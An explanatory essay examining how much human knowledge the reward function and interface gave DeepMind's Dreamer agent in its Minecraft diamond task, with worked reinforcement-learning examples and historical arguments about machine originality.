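# Do Rewards Tell a Learning Agent What to Do? How Much Human Knowledge a Reward Function Contains

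## The claim about the Minecraft agent and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and a person usually writes the rule that sets it. People disagree about how much that rule tells the program. The disagreement surfaced in April 2025 over Dreamer, a Google DeepMind program that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. A player must cut wood, make a crafting table and a pickaxe, use the pickaxe to get the material for a better one, and continue this way until they can reach the diamonds deep underground. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, Danijar Hafner, a computer scientist at the company, said that Dreamer allows AI to improve itself over time "without a human having to tell it exactly what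 to do". The same article reports that the team gave Dreamer a "plus one" each time it completed one of twelve steps towards the diamond, including making planks, making a furnace and forging an iron pickaxe.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in their scientific paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which describes Dreamer as the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". Human data would be recordings of people playing. A curriculum is a series of easier tasks that leads up to the hard one, and a list of twelve rewarded steps resembles one, at least superficially.

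Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, said so within two days, in the thread *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught* (2025). The commenter 827a held that anyone who codes a reward for each necessary step is teaching the program how to do the task: "There is no other way to look at it." Another, ks1723, argued that Hafner's sentence depends entirely on the word "exactly", because the reward function already tells the program implicitly what to do. A third, toxik, said that "99.9%" of reinforcement learning in general is engineering the environment and the rewards.

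Hafner, replying in the thread as danijar, wrote that Dreamer had no explainer videos or text from the internet, and that with a single +1 for each of twelve items "there is a lot it needs to discover by itself". FrustratedMonky recalled that when Minecraft was new, people could not work out how to make a pickaxe, so they decompiled the game and posted guides. wongarsu thought the description was more or less fair, since people who learn Minecraft also get rewarded for those steps.

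None of these arguments quite settles the matter. People get rewards too, which shows that they also have help, but not that the help is uninformative. The designers could have disclosed a good deal and still left much to be discovered. But 827a's position is also too strong. A client who pays a builder when the foundations, walls and roof are finished has specified the stages of building a house without teaching anyone to lay bricks. The best observation is probably ks1723's. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the subject by the fact that the learner "is not told which actions to take" and has to find out by trying. If "exactly what to do" means the individual actions, Hafner's sentence is true of Dreamer and of every other reinforcement learning program. Without the word "exactly", the claim would be remarkable, but the twelve rewards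 count against it.

Researchers who compare such programs count the rewards as assistance. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares a newer Minecraft program with Dreamer and lists "task rewards" among Dreamer's advantages, along with simplified crafting and faster block breaking.

### What the learning program receives

The terms needed to judge the claim are easier to follow with a small example. A corridor has three doors, one behind the other, and each door has four buttons beside it. One button opens the door. Pressing any of the others ends the attempt, and the program starts again at the beginning with all doors shut.

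The *agent* is the learning program. The *environment* is everything outside it, including the corridor, doors and buttons. Sutton and Barto also count the computation of rewards as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside a robot, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A *state* is the situation at a given step, which in the corridor is just the number of open doors. An *action* is one of the agent's available choices, here pressing one of the four buttons. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent choosing each action in each state. An agent that has learned nothing might press each button with probability one quarter, while an agent following the best policy always presses the right button at each door. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to the last door or the first mistake.

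The *reward function* is the rule, normally a piece of code, that turns events in the environment into numbers. The person or group who writes it is the *designer*. Suppose the designer in the corridor example writes a function that gives 1 when the third door opens and 0 at every other step. That 1 is a *terminal reward* because it comes only when the agent reaches the final goal. Another designer might give 1 for each door as it opens. The rewards for the first two doors are then *milestone rewards*, which the agent gets for reaching a stage on the way to the goal.

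The agent does not simply go for the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward from the present step to the end of the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ are the rewards after the first, second and third actions, the return at the start is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent open the doors on steps 1, 2 and 3. The terminal reward gives 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The milestone rewards give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The larger figure does not mean that the second agent did better, since both pressed the same three buttons. The difference that matters for learning lies in what an unfinished attempt earns:

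| Doors opened before the first mistake | Return with terminal reward | Return with milestone rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.71 |

With the terminal reward, an agent that got through two doors has the same zero as an agent that failed at once.

Discounting reduces the weight of a final reward much more in a long task than it does here. Hafner and colleagues used a discount of 0.997. Minecraft runs at twenty steps a second in their set-up, and an experienced human player needs about twenty minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond. At that pace, a reward for the diamond alone would enter the return at the start of the episode with a weight of less than one part in 10³¹. A reward for a log of wood that the player can reach in ten seconds would keep more than half its value. So besides guiding the agent toward the diamond, milestone rewards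 provide some reward early enough to have a noticeable effect on the return.

### How a number changes behaviour

Learning runs in a loop. The agent observes the state and chooses an action using its current policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. The agent has to balance repeating actions that have earned rewards against trying new ones, because an agent that only repeats itself will never find anything better.

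A well-known algorithm called Q-learning shows the adjustment at its simplest. It keeps an estimate, q(s, a), of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max q(s′, a′),

that is, towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. (If the episode has ended, only the reward counts.) Start all the estimates for the corridor at zero. With the terminal reward, every update leaves them at zero until the agent happens to press three right buttons in a row. Then the estimate for the right button at the third door begins to climb towards 1. When the agent next opens the second door, the estimate for that button starts to climb towards 0.9, because the state behind it has become worth something, and later the first button follows towards 0.81. The value of the goal travels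 backwards, one door at a time. With milestone rewards the first correct press at the first door raises an estimate immediately. The estimates for the right buttons end at 1 for the third door, 1.9 for the second and 2.71 for the first.

Dreamer's algorithm is much more complex. It learns a model of the game and trains its policy largely on sequences of events that the model predicts. The model also predicts the rewards in those sequences. It learned to do this from rewards that Dreamer received earlier in the game, which were still numbers that arrived after the event.

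The agent never reads the reward function. The designer's code may contain the words "iron pickaxe", but the agent only receives a 1 when it has made an iron pickaxe, and it has to work out which of its many preceding actions contributed. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe this as the usual arrangement. Somebody must program the reward function, yet the agent gets it as a black box, which it can query for the reward in the current situation without access to the ideas the programmer used. They think this is wasteful, and propose a way of writing reward functions that shows the agent their structure. In their example of fetching coffee for an office, the agent would know from the start that the job has two stages. Sutton and Barto also acknowledge that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards are produced. The black box is therefore only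 a convention of the field. But Dreamer did receive its rewards this way, so it did not start with a list of twelve instructions and work through them. It could not respond to the reward for a furnace until it had made a furnace, or at least until its model had learned from one to predict the reward.

The list gave Dreamer some information. Minecraft has over 350 recipes for making things, and the designers' code attached a reward to a dozen items on the way to a diamond. Someone who knew the game chose those items, and that choice affects the agent through the rewards, although the agent never receives the reasons for it.

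Both sides use the word "sparse", but it doesn't help much here because it describes how rarely rewards arrive, not how much the designer had to know to place them. Hafner and colleagues reasonably call their rewards sparse, since an episode can last 36,000 steps and at most twelve of them bring a milestone reward. *ARM-FM* (2025), which includes a diamond hunt in a Minecraft-like world, uses the same word for a reward that comes only with the diamond itself.

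### Goal, method and search

The quarrel over "exactly what to do" runs together three questions, and they can have different answers.

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the agent's task, so Dreamer's goal came from its reward and not from Dreamer itself. The milestone rewards defined a slightly odd goal, though. Dreamer received the same +1 for a stick as for a diamond, so the task as written was to collect twelve different items, of which the diamond happened to be the last. The milestone function for the corridor is odd in the same way, because nothing in it marks the third door as the main goal.

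Whether the reward specified the method depends on how finely the method is divided into steps. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to communicate "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They would reward a chess program for winning but never for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces and still lose. By that standard, a reward for each door or each tool already includes some of the "how". Yet the corridor's milestone function doesn't identify any of the three buttons, so the agent has to find them all. 827a, who speaks of teaching, is describing the stages, while Hafner, who speaks of discovery, is describing everything a player must do between them, and each is accurate about that part.

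To measure how much search a reward saves, we can count episodes. An agent that presses buttons at random opens all three doors in one episode out of 64, so it waits an average of 64 episodes for its first nonzero reward with the terminal reward, but only four with milestone rewards. The milestone rewards save a lot of search even though neither reward function specifies which buttons to press. *ARM-FM* reports something similar on its diamond task, where a standard learning algorithm consistently learned the full sequence of behaviours once the researchers had added staged rewards. The commenter toxik's "99.9%" is also an estimate of how much search the rewards save, and checking whether it is roughly right for Dreamer would require an experiment with and without the twelve rewards.

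## What the Minecraft agent was given and what it had to find

Hafner and colleagues report no run of Dreamer without the twelve rewards. But they describe their set-up in enough detail to show that they supplied more than the rewards, and to separate what they supplied from what the program had to find for itself.

The experiment ran in MineRL, a version of Minecraft used for a series of research competitions between 2019 and 2021. Each episode starts the agent in a new, randomly generated world with an empty inventory. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is thirty minutes of play. The agent then keeps what it has learned but loses everything it has gathered and starts again in another world, so remembering where it found ore would not help it.

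### Rewards, observations and buttons

The twelve items that bring a reward are a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Each brings +1, but only the first time the agent obtains it in an episode. The reward function does not enforce this order. An agent can build a furnace before it has seen any iron, for example, because a furnace takes only cobblestone. But the rules of Minecraft impose most of this order, since a player who breaks iron ore with a wooden pickaxe gets nothing from it.

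The competitions used a steeper reward scale. MineRL's *General Information*, the documentation for the competition environments, lists 1 point for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, and so on up to 256 for the iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each stage is worth twice as much as the one before, except the diamond, which is worth four times as much. An agent that collects everything gets 1,571 points, 65% of them from the diamond. In Dreamer's version, the diamond is worth one point out of twelve. The designers flattened the scale to make the return easy to interpret, but this also removed the competition's ranking of the items by importance.

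Dreamer also loses 0.01 reward for each heart of health it loses and gets 0.01 back for each heart it recovers. Hafner and colleagues "did not investigate whether this is helpful", but it can't have mattered much directly. Losses and recoveries cancel out, so going from full health to death lowers the total reward by only 0.1, or 0.2 if the software counts half-hearts, which is at most a fifth of the reward for collecting a log. Death matters more because it ends the episode, and with it the chance of reaching further milestones.

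The agent observes an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the number of each item it is carrying, the item it holds in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. A human player reads most of this off the screen, so the help is modest, although it spares the agent from having to recognise small item icons. The agent also receives a list of the largest number of each item it has carried since the episode began, which a human player's screen does not show. This list is meant to "tell the agent which milestones it has achieved". Each milestone item earns a reward only once, so an agent without such a record might go on expecting a reward for every log. The list covers the game's items in general (over 400 by the paper's count, 391 in the released software), so it does not single out the twelve that earn rewards.

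The available actions reveal much more about how to get a diamond. *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the designers' description on PyPI of the software they released, lists all 25. Eleven are general, such as walking, turning the camera, jumping, attacking and doing nothing, and one places dirt. The other thirteen are steps toward the diamond: seven craft an item, one smelts an iron ingot, two place the crafting table and the furnace, and three equip a pickaxe. In the ordinary game, a player crafts by opening a grid and using the mouse to arrange the ingredients in the right pattern, but Dreamer can make sticks with a single "craft stick" action if it has the planks.

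Dreamer's controls let the agent make only eight of the products in Minecraft's recipes, and all eight are among the twelve items that bring a reward. A player cuts or mines the other four (log, cobblestone, iron ore and diamond). Dreamer's controls leave out MineRL's buttons for making torches, axes and coal, which a player doesn't need to get diamonds. If a designer deleted every reward except the last, for the diamond, the controls would still include eight of the other eleven items. The argument on Hacker News was mostly about the rewards, though a commenter called toxik came close to this point by remarking that Dreamer's actions are "literal gameplay actions".

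These buttons make some of the early rewards fairly easy to get. An untrained agent presses the 25 buttons more or less at random, so once it has a log it will press "craft planks" after 25 steps on average, or little more than a second.

The designers also made blocks break faster. A player normally has to hold the mouse button down for some seconds to break a block. An untrained agent chooses a new action at every step, so it would have to choose "attack" every time. Hafner and colleagues put the chance of this at (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, for a block of wood already in front of the agent. (Four hundred steps would be twenty seconds, which seems too long for a log, but with three seconds the chance is still only about 10⁻⁸⁴.) They therefore let blocks break within a few steps, and argue that learning to hold a button down is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. In *DeepMind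 program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, toxik objected that this is "literally the most basic interaction of the game". Another commenter, LPisGood, remembered clicking instead of holding as a child and giving up on Minecraft after ten minutes. If people can fail at this too, the faster blocks replaced a real but small piece of knowledge.

The agent gets no reward for the other steps. To get its first log, it must recognise a tree in a very coarse picture, walk up to it, point the camera at the trunk, attack until the block breaks and pick up what falls. It earns nothing for getting closer to the tree. In the videos on Hafner and colleagues' project page, Dreamer searches for trees, swims across lakes and crosses mountains. It also gets no reward for digging down, although diamonds lie deep underground.

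### The iron pickaxe, piece by piece

The iron pickaxe is a good stage to take apart because it draws on nearly everything that came before. Suppose the agent has just made a stone pickaxe, its seventh milestone. A player in that position has to know the following, or at least act as if they did:

| What the agent needs to know | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Iron ore, a furnace, an ingot and an iron pickaxe are each worth having | Paid for, at +1 each |
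| Which few of the game's recipes matter | Built into the interface, which offers hardly any others |
| How to lay out ingots and sticks in the crafting grid | Built into the interface, as one button |
| That a block gives way only after long, unbroken effort | No longer needed, because blocks break quickly |
| What iron ore looks like and where to dig for it | Found by the agent |
| That the stone pickaxe must be in its hand to get the ore | Found by the agent |
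| That a furnace takes eight cobblestones, and the pickaxe three ingots and two sticks | Found by the agent |
| That the crafting table and the furnace must stand nearby | Found by the agent |
| How to keep clear of lava and monsters | Found by the agent, with a faint hint from the health reward |

The most interesting thing the agent had to find was how many of each item it needed. Under the game's recipes, a player who starts with nothing needs at least three logs, eleven cobblestones and three pieces of iron ore to make an iron pickaxe. The agent is rewarded only for the first of each, so after the first ingot, an agent that considered only the next reward would have no obvious reason to go back for more ore. The Minecraft agent can learn that a second and third ingot are valuable only from episodes in which it happened to have three, was near a crafting table and took the right action.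 Hafner and colleagues note that the agent has to learn to collect some items several times. They could have rewarded this too. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes an agent for the same competition task that received a reward for each needed item until it had the required number, which in effect writes the recipe's quantities into the reward.

The designers chose the stages and most of the tools. But nearly all the playing time goes to what the agent had to find for itself, because a player can craft a pickaxe in a moment but may search for iron for many minutes.

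### Learning from predicted play

Dreamer consists of three neural networks. The *world model* compresses each observation into a short code. It learns to use the code and the chosen action to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It must also reconstruct the original observation from the code, so the code has to retain most of what was on the screen. The *critic* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation. The *actor* is the policy and chooses the actions.

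While the agent plays, the computer stores its experience and trains the world model on it. To train the actor, the computer starts from a stored moment and lets the actor choose an action. The world model predicts what would follow, the actor chooses again, and so on for about sixteen steps. Actions that lead to better returns than the critic predicted become more likely. Since one stored moment can start many predicted sequences, Dreamer gets a lot of practice from each minute in the game. When asked on Hacker News how learning could work with so few rewards, Danijar Hafner thought that this practice "does some of the heavy lifting".

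The future that Dreamer "imagines", as press reports and its designers put it, is sixteen steps long, or 0.8 seconds of play. Dreamer never runs through a whole expedition from the forest to the diamonds, and during actual play it does not look ahead at all. Anything more than 0.8 seconds away affects the actor only through the critic, whose estimates spread backwards from the rewards much as the estimates for the doors in the corridor did. With Dreamer's discount, the critic has an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds. The reward for the next tool often falls within that horizon, but the reward for a distant diamond has an effect only once the critic has built up a chain of estimates leading to it.

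### Ten runs, and three other algorithms

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer ten times from scratch, for 100 million steps each. They equate this with about 100 days of play, though at twenty steps a second it comes to 58. A run took about nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game going at once. (Scientific American's "nine days of continuous play" to find a diamond is probably this computing time, since the designers put the first diamond at 30 million steps, or 17 days of play.)

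All ten runs found at least one diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that at the end of training Dreamer found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. The average return was 9.1, so in a typical episode the agent reached about nine of the twelve milestones, then died or ran out of time somewhere around the furnace and the first ingot. Experienced people can usually find a diamond in any world. The agent had learned to make stone tools fairly dependably but very rarely found a diamond, so it is generous to say that it "learned to find diamonds".

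Hafner and colleagues gave three established algorithms the same task and rewards for the same number of steps. IMPALA reached an average return of 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. Some of their runs got as far as the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Hafner and colleagues had adjusted the settings of IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, whereas Dreamer ran with its usual ones. But Dreamer used more computing power because it goes over its stored experience many more times, which is why PPO runs about ten times as fast.

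This is good evidence that the rewards alone did not teach the program to find diamonds, since the same twelve rewards and convenient set of buttons were not enough for IMPALA. Results from an earlier version of Dreamer also support this. In the first version of the preprint, from January 2023, Hafner and colleagues reported that only 24 of 40 runs found a diamond, in 50 episodes altogether, even though those runs also had twelve milestones and fast-breaking blocks. The designers changed several details of the algorithm before the later runs, and those changes are the most likely reason for the improvement.

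But the comparison varies the algorithm and keeps the rewards fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when the rewards change. The three weaker programs reached between five and seven milestones on average, which suggests that the rewards get even an ordinary algorithm a fair part of the way to the diamond. To measure the rewards' effect, we would need to train Dreamer with a reward for the diamond alone, but neither the journal paper nor the preprint does this. Later work has tended to use the environment unchanged. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), for instance, keeps all twelve rewards and reports a return of 9.1 ± 0.3 for Dreamer.

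Deep Sea, another test in the preprint, gives indirect evidence that Dreamer would struggle to find a diamond without intermediate rewards. In this toy problem, the agent descends through a grid and reaches the one worthwhile reward only by choosing the correct direction at every row. It resembles the corridor with a terminal reward, except that each correct move also carries a small penalty. Hafner and colleagues report a score of 0.00 for Dreamer and 1.00 for Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm built for exploration. Dreamer's only incentive to explore is a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which doesn't specifically reward reaching new situations. Minecraft differs from Deep Sea in many ways, and a world model might generalise better from pictures than from positions on a grid. Still, Dreamer needed tens of millions of steps to find a diamond even with eleven rewards along the way,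 and it would very probably have found none in 100 million steps without them. The success of Bootstrapped DQN suggests that this is a limitation of Dreamer and not of reinforcement learning in general.

Dreamer's world model learns its code by pursuing two goals, reconstructing observations and predicting rewards and returns. Hafner and colleagues switched off the influence of each goal in turn and found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Most of what the network knew about its surroundings therefore came from trying to predict what it would see, which involves no reward. This supports Hafner's side to some extent, but the test covered fourteen other tasks and not the diamond hunt, and in both variants the actor still learned from rewards what to do with its knowledge. An agent might learn from observation alone how stone looks, breaks and falls, and still have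 no reason to make a pickaxe out of it.

### "Sparse" rewards and "no curricula"

The designers took the word "sparse" from the competition, and it fits how rarely their rewards arrive. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), the organisers' proposal, names sparse rewards and length as the task's two crucial challenges.

In MineRL's documentation, "sparse" has a definite meaning for the diamond task. The standard version, which counts as sparse, rewards each item only once, while the "Dense" version rewards the agent every time it obtains the item. The documentation also describes a navigation task, in which the agent has to reach a marked block about 64 metres away. The sparse version of this task gives 100 points on arrival and nothing before, and the dense version rewards the agent at every moment for getting closer. "Sparse"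 therefore refers to a terminal reward in the navigation task, but to a terminal reward plus eleven milestone rewards in the diamond task. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), about a successor to Dreamer that learned from recordings of people playing, still uses the phrase "sparse binary rewards" for its tasks.

Specialists who know the benchmark will understand what "sparse" means here. Other readers, told that a program found diamonds "from sparse rewards", will most likely picture the navigation version, which gives a reward only at the end. AIcrowd's *neurips 2021 minerl competition*, the web page for the last of the diamond contests, describes the rewards more plainly, as a high reward for the diamond and "smaller, auxiliary rewards" for the items that lead to it. If Dreamer's designers had written "auxiliary rewards", much of the argument on Hacker News might not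 have happened.

The phrase "without human data or curricula" raises a similar difficulty. It is accurate about data, since Dreamer learned from its own play, while an earlier agent had begun by imitating recordings of people. A list of rewards contains human knowledge, but machine learning researchers would not normally call it data. "Curricula" is more debatable. Hafner and colleagues have in mind an earlier program whose training adapted to its progress. Dreamer's reward function was the same in the first episode and the last, every episode began with an empty inventory, and nobody moved the agent on to a harder task once it had mastered an easier one.

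827a disagreed in *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, arguing that the claim amounts to academic malpractice while conceding that the paper discloses the rewards. The accusation seems unfair because the paper lists all twelve items. But 827a has a point about the word "curricula". A curriculum keeps the next lesson within the learner's reach, and Dreamer's rewards do something close to this without anyone having to adjust them. Each item is rewarded once per episode, so an agent that already has wood can increase its return only by getting something new, which the rules of the game usually make a little harder. Hafner and colleagues correctly write "adaptive curricula" in the body of the paper, and the abstract would have been easier to defend if they had kept the adjective there.

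## Evaluating an action and naming the right one

Sutton and Barto's distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback is directly relevant to the quarrel about Dreamer. *Evaluative feedback* indicates how good the agent's action was, but not whether another action would have been better. *Instructive feedback* indicates the correct action, regardless of what the agent did. They consider the use of evaluative feedback the most important feature separating reinforcement learning from other kinds of learning. A program that imitates recordings of human players gets instructive feedback, since the recordings contain the players' actions.

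Suppose the agent in the corridor presses the second of the four buttons beside the first door, when the third is the right one. With evaluative feedback it gets a 0, which rules out one button and leaves three. With instructive feedback it gets the message "third button", as it would have after pressing the fourth. An agent that never repeats a failed button needs two and a half presses on average to find the right one among four, and thirteen to find the right one among Dreamer's 25 actions. One instruction is enough in either case. The gap narrows when there are fewer alternatives. If a door has only two buttons and the agent knows that exactly one works, a 0 for one button is as good as an instruction to press the other.

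This distinction is about the information the agent receives. Sutton and Barto also point out an advantage for the designer, who can produce a reward without knowing which actions are correct. For example, someone who writes a reward for winning at chess must be able to recognise checkmate but doesn't need to play well.

### Four rewards for the same task

A designer who wants a diamond could write at least four different reward functions:

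| What earns a reward | What the designer has to know | What the agent can credit for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | How to recognise a diamond | Anything it did in the episode |
| Each of twelve milestones | Which items lead to a diamond | Mostly what it did since the last milestone |
| Each correct movement, such as a step towards a tree | Which movements help at each moment | The movement it just made |
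| Each action that matches an expert's | What the expert would do in every situation | The action it just took, which was the only right one |

All four reward functions are evaluative. The reward always depends on what the agent did, and a reward of 0 never indicates which action it should have taken. But each row's function contains more human knowledge than the one before, and there is no limit to how much the last row's function can contain.

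To see this, choose any policy that names one action for every state, sensible or not. Pay the agent 1 when it takes the named action and 0 when it takes any other. If the task goes on for ever, an agent that follows the chosen policy has a return of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

The chosen policy is optimal because it earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step. An agent that deviates loses the reward for that step and can't make up the loss later, since no later step can give more than 1. The proof doesn't use the rules of the environment, so it works equally well for a policy of digging for diamonds and a policy of walking in circles.

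If episodes can end, the reward needs a small change. Suppose an expert walks out of a maze in ten steps, and the episode ends at the exit. Without discounting, an agent that copies the expert gets a return of 10. An agent that takes one wrong turn, walks back and then copies the expert gets 11, because the expert would also have walked back from there. A reward of 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch removes the incentive to deviate. The highest possible return is then 0, and only an agent that never deviates gets it.

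A reward function can thus contain a complete set of instructions, such as a whole walkthrough of Minecraft. The agent would still receive only numbers, so it would have to try actions to find out which ones the walkthrough recommends. If it learned about each situation separately, this would take an average of thirteen tries per situation. Evaluative feedback makes the agent slower to extract the designer's knowledge, but it doesn't limit how much knowledge the reward function can contain. The fact that rewards are only evaluative therefore doesn't show that Dreamer learned independently of human knowledge.

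In the corridor, rewarding the agent for each door it opens gives the same numbers as rewarding it for matching an expert, because each stage takes one press. The agent couldn't tell which reward it had been given. A designer could write the door reward by attaching a sensor to each door, without knowing which buttons open them, but would have to know all three correct buttons to write the expert reward. The information about the buttons comes from the doors in the first case and from the designer in the second. How much an agent can learn from a reward is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a person put into it.

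### What a reward should leave out

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might take them and still lose. Designers can still give the program their knowledge of how to win, which Sutton and Barto would put in its initial policy or initial value estimates.

In the corridor, a designer who suspects that the third button opens the first door could start the agent with a policy that presses it seven times out of ten. Or the designer could start the estimate for that button at 0.5 and the others at 0. If the guess is right, the agent saves time. If it is wrong, the agent presses the button, fails, and lowers the estimate. Experience corrects a mistaken starting point in this way, but it doesn't correct a mistaken reward, because the reward is the standard by which the agent judges its experience.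 (Some added rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, and this worry doesn't apply to them.)

The rule therefore protects the goal, but not the agent's independence. Sutton and Barto prefer a policy that starts out pressing the right button to a reward for opening a door, even though the policy contains far more direct guidance. If Dreamer's designers broke the rule, they put the goal at risk, but they did not necessarily tell the agent more than designers who followed the rule would have.

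Stating only "what" is also harder than the advice suggests. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal can be thought of as maximising total reward. The paper draws on earlier proofs that a reward based only on the current situation and action can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the person to compare every possible pair of outcomes. A designer who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure can't express that in such a reward, and some attitudes to risk can't be expressed either. This is curious given the expert-matching reward, which shows that rewards can dictate any fixed way of acting. For goals that a reward can't represent, the designer has to write a substitute and hope that the agent behaves acceptably.

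### The argument that milestones are instructions

The charge that 827a made on Hacker News, that rewarding each necessary step amounts to teaching, rests on three premises:

1. Making a step pay is a way of telling someone to do it.
2. The milestones belong to the method of getting a diamond, not to the goal.
3. The designers chose these milestones because they knew the method.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that the designers told Dreamer how to get a diamond.

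A payment normally gets people to act because it has been announced. When a town pays for empty bottles, people collect them because they have heard about the scheme. Dreamer had no advance information about its rewards. An instruction can get someone to do a thing for the first time, but the reward for a furnace couldn't prompt Dreamer to make its first one, because the reward came only after the furnace was made.

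827a could reply that training lasts for thousands of episodes. The agent may make its first furnace by accident, but it makes the later ones because of the designers' reward, much as a dog keeps sitting down because its trainer gives it biscuits. Sutton and Barto call the reward a way of "communicating to the robot", so it would be odd for a defender of reinforcement learning to deny that rewards communicate anything. I think the reply succeeds for everything after the first furnace, but it shows only that the reward tells the agent an action was worth doing, which is less than telling it which action to take.

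A defender of Dreamer might deny that the milestones are a method, since the task as written was to collect all twelve items. That describes the code correctly, but it makes the diamond only a twelfth of the goal, even though the headline was about the diamond, the item Dreamer collected least often. If the goal is instead the diamond, the other eleven items are means to it.

A better objection to the same premise is that the milestones are facts about Minecraft rather than a method. A player who mines for a diamond can't avoid any of the eleven items, so a reward for obtaining them doesn't favour one way of mining over another. In chess, by contrast, a player can win with few captures or lose with many, so a reward for captures pushes the program towards one style of play.

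But facts of this kind are most of what a beginner wants from a guide. Minecraft has hundreds of items, and knowing which eleven are unavoidable saves a lot of searching, even though it rules out no route that works. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in that the milestones mark the stages common to every method that works. How much of the "how" these stages contain depends on where one draws the line between a goal and a means. Sutton and Barto mention researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding its forward motion at every step. This rewarded the goal if the researchers wanted a robot that could walk, but a means if they wanted the robot to reach the other side of the room.

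The premise about the designers' knowledge looks the safest. Hafner's group took the rewarded items from the MineRL competitions, whose organisers chose a furnace and an iron pickaxe, rather than a bed or a boat, because they knew what a diamond requires. The argument depends only on some human having this knowledge, so it doesn't matter that Hafner's group didn't choose the items.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, because a designer can draw on knowledge of a method without putting the whole method into the reward. An examiner usually knows all the answers but leaves them out of a good question paper. Similarly, the competition's organisers knew how to find iron, but the reward for iron ore contains nothing about where to dig. Someone could even compile most of the list from the game's recipes without ever having played.

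The conclusion is therefore too strong. The designers told Dreamer which stages were worth reaching, by giving it a single number after it reached each one. Concluding that they told it "how to get a diamond" requires treating the stages as if they were the whole method.

### Whether a machine only does what people tell it

Some people would object to tallying human knowledge this way. They would argue that if a machine can only do what people tell it to do, then Dreamer's designers told it everything, whatever rewards they chose.

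The classic source for this view is Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the machine could not originate anything, and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People tend to add an "only" that isn't in her sentence, although she did deny that the machine could anticipate any truths. She also observed that the machine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as people knew the series of operations.

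Dreamer is a mixed case by that standard. Its designers knew the operations that adjust the networks after each batch of experience and programmed the computer to carry them out. Training produced the operations that turn a 64-by-64-pixel image into a decision to swim across a lake, and nobody could have written those down in advance.

The question came up again in 1960, when some programs could already learn. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what has gone in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His best example was a program for playing checkers. The programmer chooses the factors to consider, such as pieces gained or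 lost and how freely the pieces can move. The program then searches the record of past games for the weighting of these factors that best fits the games it won. According to Wiener, after ten to twenty hours the program could clearly outplay its programmer. He admitted that the list of factors was rigid, but he found originality in the tactics and even in the weights.

People chose which features of a position the checkers program would consider, and the program worked out how to act on them. The work was divided similarly for Dreamer, except that people supplied its milestones through the reward rather than through the method for evaluating positions.

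Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, malfunctions aside, puts out only what has been put into it. He held that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules.

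Samuel could lose to his program and still believe, without contradiction, that he had put everything into it. By "putting in" he meant supplying the rules, and a person can supply rules without knowing their results. The winning moves followed from rules Samuel had written, but he didn't know those moves until the program played them. Similarly, a person can know the rules of multiplication and not know the product of two long numbers until a calculator shows it.

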